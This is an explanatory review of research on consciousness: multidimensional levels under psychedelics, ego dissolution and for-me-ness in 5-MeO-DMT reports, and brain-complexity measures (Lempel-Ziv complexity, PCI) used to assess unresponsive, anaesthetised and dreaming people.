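Fortier-Davy and Millière favour the multidimensional approach but find a related weakness in Bayne and Carter's argument. The dimensions of consciousness might all contribute to an overall level, as happiness, mental health and a sense of meaning all contribute to well-being. LSD could then raise that level even though it impairs reasoning, just as a person's well-being can increase even if one of its components declines. Or the dimensions might be more like wealth, height and blood pressure, which do not add up to anything. Then even a drug that raised every score would not make someone more conscious,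 and LSD's mixed profile would be irrelevant.

Bayne and his co-authors have a separate argument that avoids this problem. If consciousness is all or nothing, no combination of scores could make one conscious person more conscious than another. But philosophers such as Andrew Lee reject the premise that consciousness is all or nothing.

The rankings depend on how the table's three numbered dimensions are weighted. If they count equally, LSD totals −1, below ordinary waking. If perception counts three times as much as each of the others, LSD totals +1, above ordinary waking, and ketamine anaesthesia totals 0, level with an alert person, although the patient cannot answer a question. Someone who thinks consciousness is only a matter of experience might accept the ketamine result, and might drop the row about speech and action, but someone who thinks consciousness is for guiding behaviour would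 find that result absurd.

A theory of consciousness could supply the weights. Integrated information theory describes both the amount of consciousness and its structure, and *Restructuring consciousness* (Gallimore, 2015) uses it to explain how psychedelics might change each. On this theory, a psychedelic state could be both higher and different. But nobody can calculate integrated information, the theory's central quantity, for a whole human brain, so the theory does not yet provide a ranking that researchers can check.

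Without an agreed way to combine the dimensions of consciousness, calling the LSD state higher mostly expresses a view about which of the drug's effects matter. There is much stronger evidence that LSD changes several aspects of consciousness in different directions than that it raises consciousness overall.

### Which dimensions, and which psychedelic state?

Fortier-Davy and Millière also object to treating "the psychedelic state" as one state. A single score for a drug would average over differences between doses and between moments of the same experience. A low dose of LSD or psilocybin can make people think about themselves more often, while a higher dose can temporarily stop such thoughts. One person who took around 500 micrograms of LSD reported barely being able to see, so even the +1 for perception may not hold at every dose. A high dose of DMT can produce strong bodily sensations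 and then, moments later, a complete loss of them.

Researchers also haven't agreed on a list of dimensions. Fortier-Davy and Millière suggest adding how real an experience seems, which might help distinguish LSD from drugs that cause people to mistake hallucinations for real events. But researchers could keep adding or dividing dimensions indefinitely, so they would need some reason to stop.

Researchers have recently tried to find the dimensions in people's reports instead of choosing them in advance. By 2025, they were using questionnaire scores to place drugs and non-drug methods of altering consciousness in a shared space and compare the experiences they produce. This could show which effects tend to occur together, though the results depend on which questions the questionnaires include.

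It might also show whether any state scores higher than ordinary waking on every dimension. Carter once assumed that such a state existed but now doubts it, because richer sensation may compete with concentration. For example, people often turn music down when they need to think.

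## Can experience continue without a sense of self or any content?

After a high dose of a psychedelic or a blow to the head, some people describe an experience with almost no content. They say they were awake, but there were no objects, no time passed and nobody was having the experience. If they are right, many philosophers are wrong to think that every experience includes some awareness of oneself as its subject.

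In *Psychedelic ego-dissolution*, Day and Zahavi (2026) defend the claim that all experience includes self-awareness. They quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that being conscious of something without being aware of this consciousness would be an unconscious experience. One clear case of experience without self-awareness, even in a rare drug state, would refute their claim, but not the more modest claim that ordinary experience includes self-awareness.

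### Kinds of self-awareness

The philosopher Raphaël Millière distinguishes six kinds of self-awareness and argues that people can lose each of them while still conscious. The table groups his six into four and adds a more basic kind that other philosophers defend. The last column comes from Day and Zahavi's analysis of 411 written accounts of taking the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, nearly all from the website Erowid.

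| Kind of self-awareness | A case in which it seems to be missing | Accounts describing its loss |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about oneself, including one's identity and life story | Someone absorbed in solving an equation | 5.6% |
| Sensing where one is in space or time | A deafblind woman relaxing in the bath | 15.6% |
| Feeling that one's body and its movements are one's own | A patient who insists that their arm belongs to someone else | 9.5% |
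| Feeling that one's thoughts are one's own and under one's control | A patient with schizophrenia who feels that somebody else's thoughts are in their head | 2.2% |
| Being aware of one's own experience as it happens | Disputed | Disputed |

The percentages are probably too low, because people wrote whatever they liked and nobody asked them about each kind.

Philosophers call the most basic sense of self *for-me-ness*. A person with a headache is aware of it in a way that nobody else can be, even if they are not thinking about themselves. A person could lose all sense of their name, location, body and control over their thoughts and still have for-me-ness, so the main dispute is whether experience can continue without it.

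### Measuring ego dissolution

In *Ego-Dissolution and Psychedelics*, Nour, Evans and colleagues (2016) tested an eight-item questionnaire, the Ego-Dissolution Inventory. People rate each item from 0 ("no, not more than usually") to 100 ("yes, entirely or completely"). In an online survey, 691 people used it to describe 1,828 experiences with psychedelics, cocaine or alcohol. Scores rose with the dose of psychedelics but not with the dose of cocaine or alcohol. People who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others, so the researchers treated all eight as measuring one thing. The scores were largely unrelated to ego inflation, an exaggerated self-assurance.

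The items listed in *Classic Psychedelics and Human–Animal Relations* nevertheless describe several different experiences, including "I lost all sense of ego", "I felt at one with the universe" and feeling less absorbed by one's own concerns. A person can feel at one with the universe, or stop worrying about work, without any doubt about who they are. In *Cross-validation of the ego dissolution scale*, Lynn, McDonald and colleagues (2023) gave 527 students a different questionnaire about ego dissolution in everyday life and found that loss of ego and feelings of unity formed separate factors. The two may occur together on psychedelics but separately in ordinary life.

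Day and Zahavi also object that the inventory never explains what "self" or "ego" means. Someone who scores 100 has had a powerful experience, but the score does not show which kinds of self-awareness they lost.

### The self as a prediction

In 2017 the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans proposed an explanation of ego dissolution based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive by modelling their causes. The brain explains signals from outside by modelling objects. According to *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects*, it explains signals it generates itself by attributing them to a single lasting entity, the self. Letheby and Gerrans suggest that psychedelics loosen this model of the self. Thoughts and feelings continue, but the brain no longer binds them together as belonging to one owner.

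Letheby and Gerrans conclude that ego dissolution is partly accurate, because it removes the illusion of a self that never existed. This does not follow from the theory, since a drug that disrupted the brain's model of a room would not remove the room. Day and Zahavi add that Letheby and Gerrans define the self as a lasting, separate thing that owns and starts thoughts. Few philosophers think ordinary self-awareness involves such a thing, and a person who stopped feeling like one might still have other kinds of self-awareness.

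*Consciousness in active inference* describes a later version of the theory that focuses on action. The brain normally predicts the sensations its own actions will cause and partly cancels them, which helps it tell them apart from sensations with outside causes. If this cancelling fails, a person's own movements or thoughts may seem to come from elsewhere. This could explain why people feel they have lost control of their thoughts, but it is less clear why they would also lose their sense of place.

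Drugs that act in different ways, including ketamine and those that activate the kappa opioid receptor, can produce ego dissolution. In *Looking for the Self*, Millière (2017) therefore considers ego dissolution a promising way to study how the brain produces a sense of self, but urges caution about brain scans. If activity in a region falls as the sense of self disappears, the region may be necessary for that sense without being enough to produce it.

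### 5-MeO-DMT

5-MeO-DMT is the drug that features most often in this debate. Chemists can make it, and the toad *Incilius alvarius* secretes it from its skin. It is related to DMT but tends to produce fewer visions, perhaps because it strongly activates the serotonin 1A receptor as well as the 2A receptor. *A narrative synthesis of research with 5-MeO-DMT* gives a typical inhaled dose as roughly 6 to 20 milligrams. The effects peak within two to five minutes and end within half an hour.

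In *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, Timmermann, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 14 people who inhaled 5-MeO-DMT at ceremonies in the Netherlands and Spain. As soon as each person had recovered, an interviewer spent 30 to 60 minutes helping them describe the experience moment by moment, without explaining or judging it. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into phases.

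Most people first felt their body, vision or thoughts dissolve, collapse or expand. Six then lost much of their awareness of their surroundings and had intense feelings, and some felt they had become those feelings. Six people, not necessarily the same ones, described an "abstract" phase in which they had no body, thoughts or personal identity but sensed some simple form. One sensed a rose-coloured pyramid without seeing it.

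Four people reached a phase the researchers call "everything/nothing". They said there was no space, time, thoughts, body or division between themselves and anything else. One recalled a blissful, enormous "whiteness" and said, "There was no controller, or observer". Their surroundings and sense of self then returned, usually gradually and in an order that varied. One person began to feel separate from the room again after feeling their shoulders and wondering why there were people there.

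Even these accounts describe experiences with some content, because whiteness and bliss are both content. A patient in the case report *5-MeO-DMT for post-traumatic stress disorder* also described whiteness. She said, "I had no identity. I was still alive, but my body was gone." Yet she remembered feeling warm and calm, as if her body were melting.

Other people have gaps in their memory of the experience. In Spain, where the average dose was 28.7 milligrams, five of the eight participants said parts of the experience were impossible or very difficult to recall. Nobody said this in the Netherlands, where the average dose was 15.4 milligrams. Timmermann and colleagues suggest there may be a best dose for studying these states, high enough to empty experience of content but low enough for people to remember it. The people with gaps may have had an experience and forgotten it, or may have been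 briefly unconscious.

How often people lose all sense of self also depends on who takes the drug and how. Ermakova, Dunbar and colleagues interviewed 32 volunteers who had never taken a psychedelic before and who received 5-MeO-DMT through the nose in a placebo-controlled trial. According to Day and Zahavi, most kept some sense of self even at high doses. In *Intensity of Mystical Experiences Occasioned by 5-MeO-DMT*, by contrast, 15 of 20 people at a retreat in Mexico reported a "complete mystical experience". The two studies are not directly comparable, because the people at the retreat inhaled the drug, had chosen a spiritual setting and were assessed with the Mystical Experience Questionnaire.

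### Slow waves in an awake brain

In 2025 George Blackburne and colleagues published EEG recordings of 29 healthy people before and after they inhaled 12 milligrams of synthetic 5-MeO-DMT. After the drug, slow waves grew stronger but less organised. They differed more from one part of the head to another, were brief, and no longer travelled forwards and backwards across the cortex as they usually do. Overall brain activity became slower and more stable.

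*The void and the brain* (2025), a commentary on the study, notes that alpha waves did not weaken significantly, although they do on other psychedelics. Timmermann and colleagues found weaker alpha waves, and weaker beta waves at the back of the head, but had usable recordings from only nine people. The two studies used different doses and conditions, so it is unclear which result is typical.

Experiments on mice confirm that slow waves can occur in an awake animal on this drug. In *Vigilance state dissociation induced by 5-MeO-DMT in mice*, Bréant, Prius Mengual and colleagues (2026) recorded large slow waves while mice explored, groomed and built nests. During these waves, groups of neurons briefly fell silent together, as they do in deep sleep. But the mice also had fast brain activity typical of waking, and their pupils widened by 75%. Blocking the 1A receptor prevented the pupils from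 widening but made the slow waves stronger, so the two effects depend on partly different mechanisms.

These recordings fit both explanations of what people report. A brain with slow waves might support a very simple experience, or the waves might mark moments when the person experienced nothing. Timmermann and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the EEGs of people who reported a complete loss of self and those who kept some of it, but they averaged the recordings over five minutes, so they could have missed a change that lasted only a few seconds.

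### Minimal phenomenal experience

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger studies what he calls *minimal phenomenal experience*, the simplest experience a person can have. His main examples come from meditators of various traditions who describe being awake and aware, but of nothing in particular. He suggests that these experiences depend on tonic alertness, the brain's steady readiness to respond, unlike the brief alertness caused by a sudden noise. The brain monitors how alert it is, so if thoughts, sensations and the sense of self all fade, it may still represent its own wakefulness, and the person experiences simply being awake.

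On this account, the only content of "pure awareness" is wakefulness. It need not include a self, because the brain could represent that it is awake without representing someone who is awake. A defender of for-me-ness could answer that awareness of being awake is already a simple form of self-awareness.

States like this challenge the entropic brain hypothesis, which links richer experience to more varied brain activity. Psychedelics such as LSD fit the hypothesis well, because they increase both. But *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (Mago, Lopez-Sola and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which brain activity also became more varied during meditation with very little content. Early results suggest that 5-MeO-DMT may have a similar effect.

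To explain this, Mago and colleagues separate two quantities. *Entropy* here is how uncertain the brain's beliefs are about what is causing its sensations. *Complexity* is how far the evidence from the senses has changed those beliefs:

complexity = the sum of q × log₂(q ÷ p)

For each possible cause, p is the probability the brain gives it before the evidence arrives and q is the probability afterwards. If the brain starts with 32 equally likely causes and the evidence reduces them to eight, the remaining uncertainty is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the cause, and the complexity is two bits. If the brain instead starts with eight equally likely causes and gives the evidence no weight, the uncertainty is again three bits, but the complexity is zero because the probabilities have not changed.

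Mago and colleagues propose that the richness of experience follows complexity, meaning how much the brain's beliefs change in response to the senses. On LSD, the brain relaxes its expectations but still takes in the senses, so its beliefs change a lot. On 5-MeO-DMT or in deep meditation, it relaxes its expectations but also gives the senses little weight, so its beliefs change little and experience is nearly empty. This accounts for the difference, but nobody has measured these beliefs directly. Recordings show how varied brain signals are, and the explanation holds only if this variety is closely related to the uncertainty of the beliefs the signals carry.

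### Coming round without a name

People can also lose much of their self-awareness without a drug. In the essay "Of Practice", Michel de Montaigne describes a riding accident in which one of his men rode into him at full speed. Montaigne's companions thought he was dead and carried him towards home. As he revived, he could at first see only light. He did not know where he had come from or where he was going, and he felt pleasantly languid, as if his life were slipping away and he only had to let it go. Others told him he had asked for a horse for his wife when he saw her struggling along the road. He believed these words had come from his senses without any real thought.

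Jean-Jacques Rousseau had a similar experience in 1776, when a large dog running in front of a carriage knocked him down on a road near Paris. In the Second Walk of his *Reveries of the Solitary Walker*, he says he woke and saw the night sky, some stars and a few leaves. He did not know who or where he was and felt no pain or fear. He watched his blood flow as he might have watched a stream, without thinking of it as his. When people asked where he lived, he could not tell them.

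Montaigne and Rousseau both had head injuries, which can cause much longer confusion and memory loss than a faint. Their accounts are also literary, and each man may have shaped his memories to fit his ideas. Montaigne wanted to show that dying might be easy, and Rousseau elsewhere praises the simple feeling of existing as a source of happiness. The accounts are still good evidence that someone can be conscious without knowing their name or location, but neither describes a complete loss of self or content. Rousseau, for example, saw the stars and felt that his existence filled everything he saw.

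In the 1880s, the physiologist Alexandre Herzen wrote that a person coming round from a faint has, for a moment, a vague and limitless sense of existing, with no distinction between "me" and "not me". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James says that as chloroform wore off, he seemed to wake to a sense of his own existence as something added to what was already there. He also quotes a Philadelphia doctor who, under ether, was aware only of two endless parallel lines in rapid motion and a whirring sound, and had no idea that anything was watching the lines.

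The doctor's account is more useful than reports of a void for testing the claim about self-awareness, because he remembered two lines and could not have mistaken a gap in his memory for an experience of them. But he might have had a faint sense of watching the lines and forgotten it.

### No self, or very little?

Letheby has argued since 2020 that some people on 5-MeO-DMT lose even for-me-ness. One of his main examples is the writer Michael Pollan, who reported that his "I" had exploded and that there was a thought but no thinker to have it.

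Day and Zahavi think people like Pollan keep for-me-ness and lose almost everything else. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 of the 411 accounts, and 69 of these described an extreme form. Someone with no sense of their name, body or location and no control over their thoughts might well say that they had ceased to exist, even if they were still barely aware of themselves. Pollan describes the ego as an "inner neurotic" concerned with getting ahead and being liked, so he may have meant only that this part of him had gone. Many people also said that they couldn't put the experience into words or could hardly remember it.

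Day and Zahavi also point out that people often felt terror or bliss, and ask how they could have unless the experience mattered to someone. But a frightened animal need not think of itself as the one in danger, and a person might feel terror without a sense of whose terror it is. One person wrote, "I was not experiencing terror and dread—I was terror and dread". Fear of being dead is better evidence for their view, because it is hard to fear one's own death without some idea of oneself.

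Millière's position is closer to Day and Zahavi's than it first appears. He now accepts that every conscious experience has for-me-ness, but he calls an experience "selfless" if the person is not aware of themselves *as* themselves. Day and Zahavi recognise that this part of the dispute is largely about words. They disagree more substantially with Letheby, who thinks for-me-ness itself can disappear.

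Whether the drug reports can settle that depends on what for-me-ness is. If it means only that someone feels the experience, every experience has it by definition and no report could show otherwise. If it is a separate feature that people could notice, reports that it was missing are at least some evidence that experience can occur without it. Day and Zahavi deny that it is a separate feature and think it misguided to look for exceptions. This protects their claim from the drug reports, but also means the reports give the claim little independent support.

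### How could anyone remember it?

Metzinger raised a different objection in 2003, which questions whether anyone could truthfully report a selfless experience from memory. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A person says they remember an experience in which there was no self.
2. To remember an experience as one's own is to remember living through it.
3. A person can remember it in this way only if they were aware of it as happening to them at the time.
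4. That awareness is a form of self-awareness.
5. So either the person had some self-awareness, or they are not really remembering the experience as their own.

Millière rejects the third step. Many psychologists and philosophers think the brain partly rebuilds a memory each time a person recalls it, using general knowledge as well as stored traces. A person knows that they took the drug and that nobody else could have had the experience, so they may add themselves to the memory afterwards. They may also say "I" because it is hard to describe an experience grammatically without it. Some people object to the word even as they use it. One wrote after taking ketamine, "I use the word 'I' after-the-fact".

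Some memories may not be about oneself. Someone can remember a winning goal from a televised football match by picturing the ball going in, without picturing themselves on the sofa. The Philadelphia doctor might have remembered his two lines in a similar way and worked out later that he was the one who had seen them.

These replies show that a person could remember a selfless experience, but they also make the reports less reliable. If the brain can add a sense of self when it rebuilds a memory, it can also leave one out. Someone who recalls whiteness and bliss but no sense of self may have had a faint one and failed to store it. They may be unable to tell whether they remember having no sense of self or just don't remember having one.

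Some people who report a void may have had no experience at all. They may remember the drug taking hold and then the room returning, and describe the gap as "nothing". This could explain accounts that mention only emptiness or timelessness, but it is less convincing for people who remember whiteness, terror or moving lines.

The reports therefore make it likely that people can lose their sense of identity, of location and of having a body at the same time and still have an experience. The evidence that they can also lose for-me-ness is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence that experience can continue with no content.

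Timmermann and colleagues recommend questioning people during the experience, as they did with DMT, so that reports rely less on memory. But to answer, someone in the "everything/nothing" phase would have to realise that the question was for them, which might restore the awareness that the researchers wanted to show was missing.

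## Can brain recordings show whether an unresponsive person is conscious?

Brain activity can be recorded even when a person cannot answer questions. Researchers have therefore looked for a feature of brain activity that is present whenever someone has an experience and absent when they have none. Slow waves grow as propofol makes people unresponsive, but they also grow on DMT, when people are awake and having intense visions, so they are not the reliable sign of unconsciousness they once seemed to be. The leading alternatives measure the complexity of either the brain's ongoing activity or its response to a magnetic pulse.

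### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity is based on a method that computers use to compress files. A file full of repetition compresses well, and a varied one does not. To apply the method to an EEG, researchers:

1. Measure the strength of the signal at each electrode from moment to moment.
2. Write 1 when the signal is stronger than that electrode's average and 0 when it is weaker.
3. Join the digits from all the electrodes into one long string.
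4. Cut the string into pieces from left to right, ending each piece as soon as it forms a sequence that does not start anywhere earlier in the string.
5. Count the pieces.

The two strings below each have eight ones and eight zeros, so they differ only in the order.

| | String | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0101010101010101 | 0 · 1 · 01010101010101 | 3 |
| Varied | 0100111010001011 | 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000 · 1011 | 7 |

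In the regular string, everything after the second digit repeats what came before, so the last 14 digits count as one piece, while new sequences keep appearing in the varied string. Versions of the method cut the string slightly differently, but Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, tried several and got nearly identical results. They divided the number of pieces by the number for the same digits in random order, so a score near 1 means that the signal is about as varied as noise.

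They applied this to recordings of seven healthy people before, during and after propofol anaesthesia. Complexity fell when people became unresponsive. *Tensor decomposition reveals discrete cortical reorganization under graded propofol anesthesia* (2026) also reports that the EEG of 17 people became simpler as the drug's concentration rose through four levels.

Random noise gets the highest possible complexity score, so a high score alone cannot show that a person is conscious. The score also doesn't show whether different parts of the brain are communicating. It measures only how varied their activity is, so it could rise if two areas stopped influencing each other.

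### The perturbational complexity index

Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, developed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to measure variety and communication together. They held a magnetic coil against the head and sent a brief pulse through the skull, which made neurons in a small area of the cortex fire. They then calculated the score as follows:

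1. Record the EEG for about 300 milliseconds after the pulse, repeat this 150 times or more, and average the responses.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex produced the average response.
3. Make a grid with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the pulse caused statistically significant activity and 0 everywhere else.
4. Compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv method.
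5. Adjust for the proportion of ones, because a nearly empty grid and a nearly full one both compress easily.

A low PCI score can mean that the response stayed close to the coil, or that it spread widely but was much the same everywhere. One volunteer's recordings show both. When the volunteer was awake, the pulse set off a chain of different responses across the cortex, and PCI was 0.51. During deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response, and PCI was 0.21. A stronger pulse during deep sleep set off a slow wave over much of the cortex, but PCI was still only 0.23.

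| State | PCI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.44–0.67 | 32 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol, still responsive | 0.34–0.42 | 6 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking | 0.46 | 1 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 | 6 |
| Unresponsive on midazolam | 0.23–0.31 | 6 |
| Unresponsive on propofol | 0.13–0.30 | 6 |
| Unresponsive on xenon | 0.12–0.31 | 6 |

Because the drugs act in different ways, the low scores are less likely to be a side effect of one of them. Waking and unresponsive people's responses were similar at first and diverged about 100 milliseconds after the pulse. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* describes the same pattern in nine rats stimulated through electrodes inside the brain. Under propofol, the rats' responses started normally, but from about 80 milliseconds onwards they were simpler than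 when the rats were awake.

Researchers leave about two seconds between pulses, so 150 pulses take at least five minutes, much longer than most faints last. A PCI score is also an average over several minutes, during which a sedated person might drift in and out of a dream. Lempel-Ziv complexity needs only a few seconds of recording, so Martial and colleagues could measure the complexity of ongoing brain activity in people who fainted.

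### How researchers set the threshold

To use PCI on someone whose state is unknown, doctors need a cutoff score that separates conscious people from unconscious ones. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) looked for this cutoff in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*. They measured PCI in 150 people who could say afterwards whether they had experienced anything. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious group included people who were awake, dreaming or on ketamine. The unconscious group included people in non-REM sleep or under propofol, midazolam or xenon.

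A threshold of 0.31 separated the groups without error. This result slightly overstates the threshold's accuracy, because the researchers chose it to fit these same people.

They then tested 81 patients with severe brain injuries who could not communicate. Of these, 38 were minimally conscious, meaning they showed real but inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. PCI was above the threshold in 36 of them (95%). The other 43 were in a vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Nine of these also scored above the threshold.

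A separate group in Moscow got similar results. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found scores above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 patients in a vegetative state. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth patient's outcome was unknown.

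These high-scoring vegetative patients are the people the test is meant to find, but their results are also the hardest to check. They may be conscious and unable to show it, or the test may be wrong. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026), an international expert review, explains that a brain injury can cut patients off from their senses as well as their muscles, so a useful test has to bypass both. PCI does this, but a low score can also mislead, because damaged cortex under the coil may not respond even if the rest of the brain works. Researchers therefore test several places when possible and use the highest score, but in half of the Moscow patients they could test only one.

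### Propofol, xenon and ketamine

Ketamine is a harder test, because people can be deeply unresponsive on it and still describe dreams afterwards. *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (Sarasso, Boly and colleagues, 2015) reports the Liège experiment in which 18 volunteers each received one of the three drugs.

| Drug | Average PCI, awake | Average PCI, unresponsive | Slow waves per minute | Reports on waking |
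|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | 13 | None |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | 24 | One vague impression |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | 3 | Long dreams from all six |

The effect of the pulse stayed near the coil under propofol and spread across the cortex as one large, uniform wave under xenon. Under ketamine, it moved between distant areas much as it does in awake people. Every volunteer on ketamine scored at least 0.35, and none on propofol or xenon scored above 0.30.

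PCI therefore does not simply measure responsiveness. It is less certain that it measures experience, because everyone on ketamine reported dreaming and nobody on propofol did. Complexity might have stayed high on ketamine because the volunteers were dreaming, or because ketamine, unlike propofol, does not strengthen inhibition in the cortex. Researchers could test these explanations by comparing dreamers with non-dreamers on the same drug.

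Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all the volunteers on propofol and xenon forgot their dreams, because the volunteers were healthy, had received only one drug, and answered questions within minutes of recovering. The researchers also argue that the ketamine dreams did not arise only on waking, because the accounts were long and coherent. Four volunteers hallucinated as they came round and could distinguish these hallucinations from an earlier, longer experience unrelated to the room. Both arguments are reasonable but rely on the volunteers' memories.

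High complexity on ketamine may also depend on the dose. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* found that ketamine reduced the complexity of macaques' brain activity at surgical doses, though much less than propofol did.

### Psychedelics and the entropic brain

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, measured Lempel-Ziv complexity in people who were awake but in an altered state. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Fifteen people had taken LSD, 14 psilocybin and 19 a low dose of ketamine. Complexity was higher on all three drugs than on a placebo, most clearly in how varied the activity at each location was over time.

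Psychedelics also weaken some of the brain's regular rhythms, which alone would make a signal harder to compress. The researchers tested for this using artificial signals with the same mix of frequencies but random timing, and found that the change in frequencies did not explain the whole increase.

Some ratings of the experience rose with complexity. According to *A unified model of ketamine's dissociative and psychedelic properties*, the link was strongest for ketamine. But people gave the ratings after most of the effects had worn off, about eight hours after the dose for LSD.

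These results fit the entropic brain hypothesis, which one of the researchers, Robin Carhart-Harris, proposed with colleagues in 2014. Entropy here means how unpredictable the brain's activity is. The hypothesis holds that, within limits, experience becomes richer as entropy increases. Entropy is low in deep anaesthesia, higher in ordinary waking, and higher still in the psychedelic state.

Ort and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, measured both PCI and the complexity of ongoing brain activity in people who had taken psilocybin. Ongoing activity became more complex when their eyes were closed. Their response to the magnetic pulse also differed from normal, but its complexity, which PCI measures, did not change. *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reports the same disagreement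 between the two measures with low doses of ketamine.

The likely reason is that PCI also depends on communication between brain areas. If a psychedelic makes these areas more independent of each other, their ongoing activity becomes more varied, but a pulse in one area won't necessarily have more complex effects elsewhere. PCI may therefore measure whether the brain can support experience, while Lempel-Ziv complexity may be more sensitive to changes in the experience of someone who is already conscious. If so, psilocybin changes experience without making the brain more capable of having it, and whether the result counts as a higher level of consciousness depends on which measure is used.

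### Unconscious or only disconnected?

A brain recording that differs between awake and anaesthetised people could reflect a loss of experience or only a loss of contact with the surroundings. To separate the two, Casey and colleagues (2022) repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine, ketamine and ordinary sleep, and asked what they had experienced just before waking. They could then compare periods of dreaming with periods from which volunteers reported no experience. Kordas reviewed experiments of this kind and concludes that many supposed EEG signs of unconsciousness also changed when people lost contact with their surroundings. None of the measures was specific to whether people had an experience.

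A monitor that detects disconnection would still be useful in surgery, since a patient who is dreaming does not hear the surgeon. But it could not show whether an unresponsive patient was having any experience. The case is stronger for PCI, which was high during ketamine dreams and in the one REM sleeper who reported a dream. Evidence that PCI distinguishes dreaming from no experience under a single anaesthetic would be much more convincing.

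### Slow waves in conscious people

Frohlich and colleagues (2021) reviewed cases in which people seem to be conscious despite large slow waves. There is good reason to expect slow waves to prevent experience, because the silent period in each wave interrupts communication across the cortex. But children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects development, have very large delta waves while awake and reacting to people. Large delta waves also occur in some conscious people with epilepsy and in people who still respond on propofol. The high scorers in the fainting experiment and awake people on 5-MeO-DMT are further examples.

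The effect of a slow wave may depend on how far it spreads. A wave that silences one area while its neighbours remain active might leave enough communication for experience. Slow waves were occasional and irregular on ketamine, but frequent and rhythmic on propofol and xenon. Scalp electrodes record the combined activity of many neurons, so a large wave does not prove that all of them are falling silent.

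Frohlich and colleagues recommend measuring complexity as well as slow waves, to avoid mistaking a conscious person for an unconscious one. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues describe brain-injured, minimally conscious patients whose EEG consisted mostly of delta waves with very little alpha. A doctor relying on those rhythms could have judged them unconscious, but the complexity index (PCI) indicated that every minimally conscious patient in the study was capable of consciousness.

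### Rats that stayed anaesthetised

A high score would also be misleading if complexity rose without any return of consciousness. Pal and colleagues (2020) tested this in rats breathing sevoflurane. Some rats woke despite the anaesthetic when researchers put a drug that mimics acetylcholine into their prefrontal cortex. Other rats received the same drug in the parietal cortex, or noradrenaline in either area, and did not wake.

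EEG complexity rose by a similar amount in the rats that woke and the rats that did not. Slow waves also weakened in the rats that did not wake. Sevoflurane had reduced coordination between areas of the cortex at high gamma frequencies, and this coordination did not recover even in the rats that woke. Changes that researchers usually attribute to losing or regaining consciousness can therefore come from the drugs instead.

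The rats that stayed still might have been conscious but unable to move, and they couldn't report what they experienced. Without some other sign of experience, the results show that complexity can vary independently of wakefulness, but not that it can vary independently of experience.

*State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* reports that, after propofol, rats turned themselves upright while their EEG complexity was still below its waking level. In Mashour and colleagues' volunteers, by contrast, complexity was back to normal before they responded. The species, drugs and frequencies differed, so one threshold for spontaneous complexity may not suit every situation.

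### What two theories predict

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts influence each other in a way that cannot be reduced to the parts acting separately. On this theory, a person should lose consciousness if activity in the cortex becomes either isolated or uniform. Casali and colleagues, who include Tononi, based PCI on this idea, and the local response under propofol and the uniform one under xenon fit it well. The theory can also accommodate dreams under ketamine, because activity in the cortex remains complex.

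Global workspace theory predicts that consciousness disappears when the workspace, a network that includes the frontal and parietal cortex, can no longer share information widely. Many researchers treat an EEG wave called the P3b as a sign that information has reached the workspace. The P3b occurs roughly 300 milliseconds or more after someone notices a relevant stimulus.

Even at low doses, ketamine suppresses the P3b much as propofol does. It also weakens connections from the front of the brain to the back. Sarasso and colleagues point out that people on ketamine nevertheless report vivid dreams. They suggest that the P3b and these connections reflect contact with the surroundings, or abilities such as planning, rather than experience itself.

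This counts against using the P3b as a test for consciousness, but not necessarily against the theory, because a dream could fill the workspace while sounds from the room fail to reach it. The weaker connections are a bigger problem for the theory, although those that remain might be enough.

High PCI does not clearly favour one theory, because a workspace that shares information widely should also produce complex responses to a pulse. More than one theory also predicts a loss of variety under anaesthesia. Uhrig and colleagues (2018) describe their earlier finding that propofol reduced the range of brain activity patterns and made the remaining patterns follow the brain's anatomical connections more closely. Ugail and Howard (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*, note that measures of integration and variety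 can be interpreted in terms of each theory.

The theories disagree more clearly about which part of the brain matters most for experience. In *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2016), Koch, Massimini and colleagues argue that experience depends mainly on a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, and that the frontal and parietal network is more important for doing tasks and reporting. In workspace theory, the front of the brain has a larger role. PCI cannot show which view is right, because it combines responses from across the cortex into one number.

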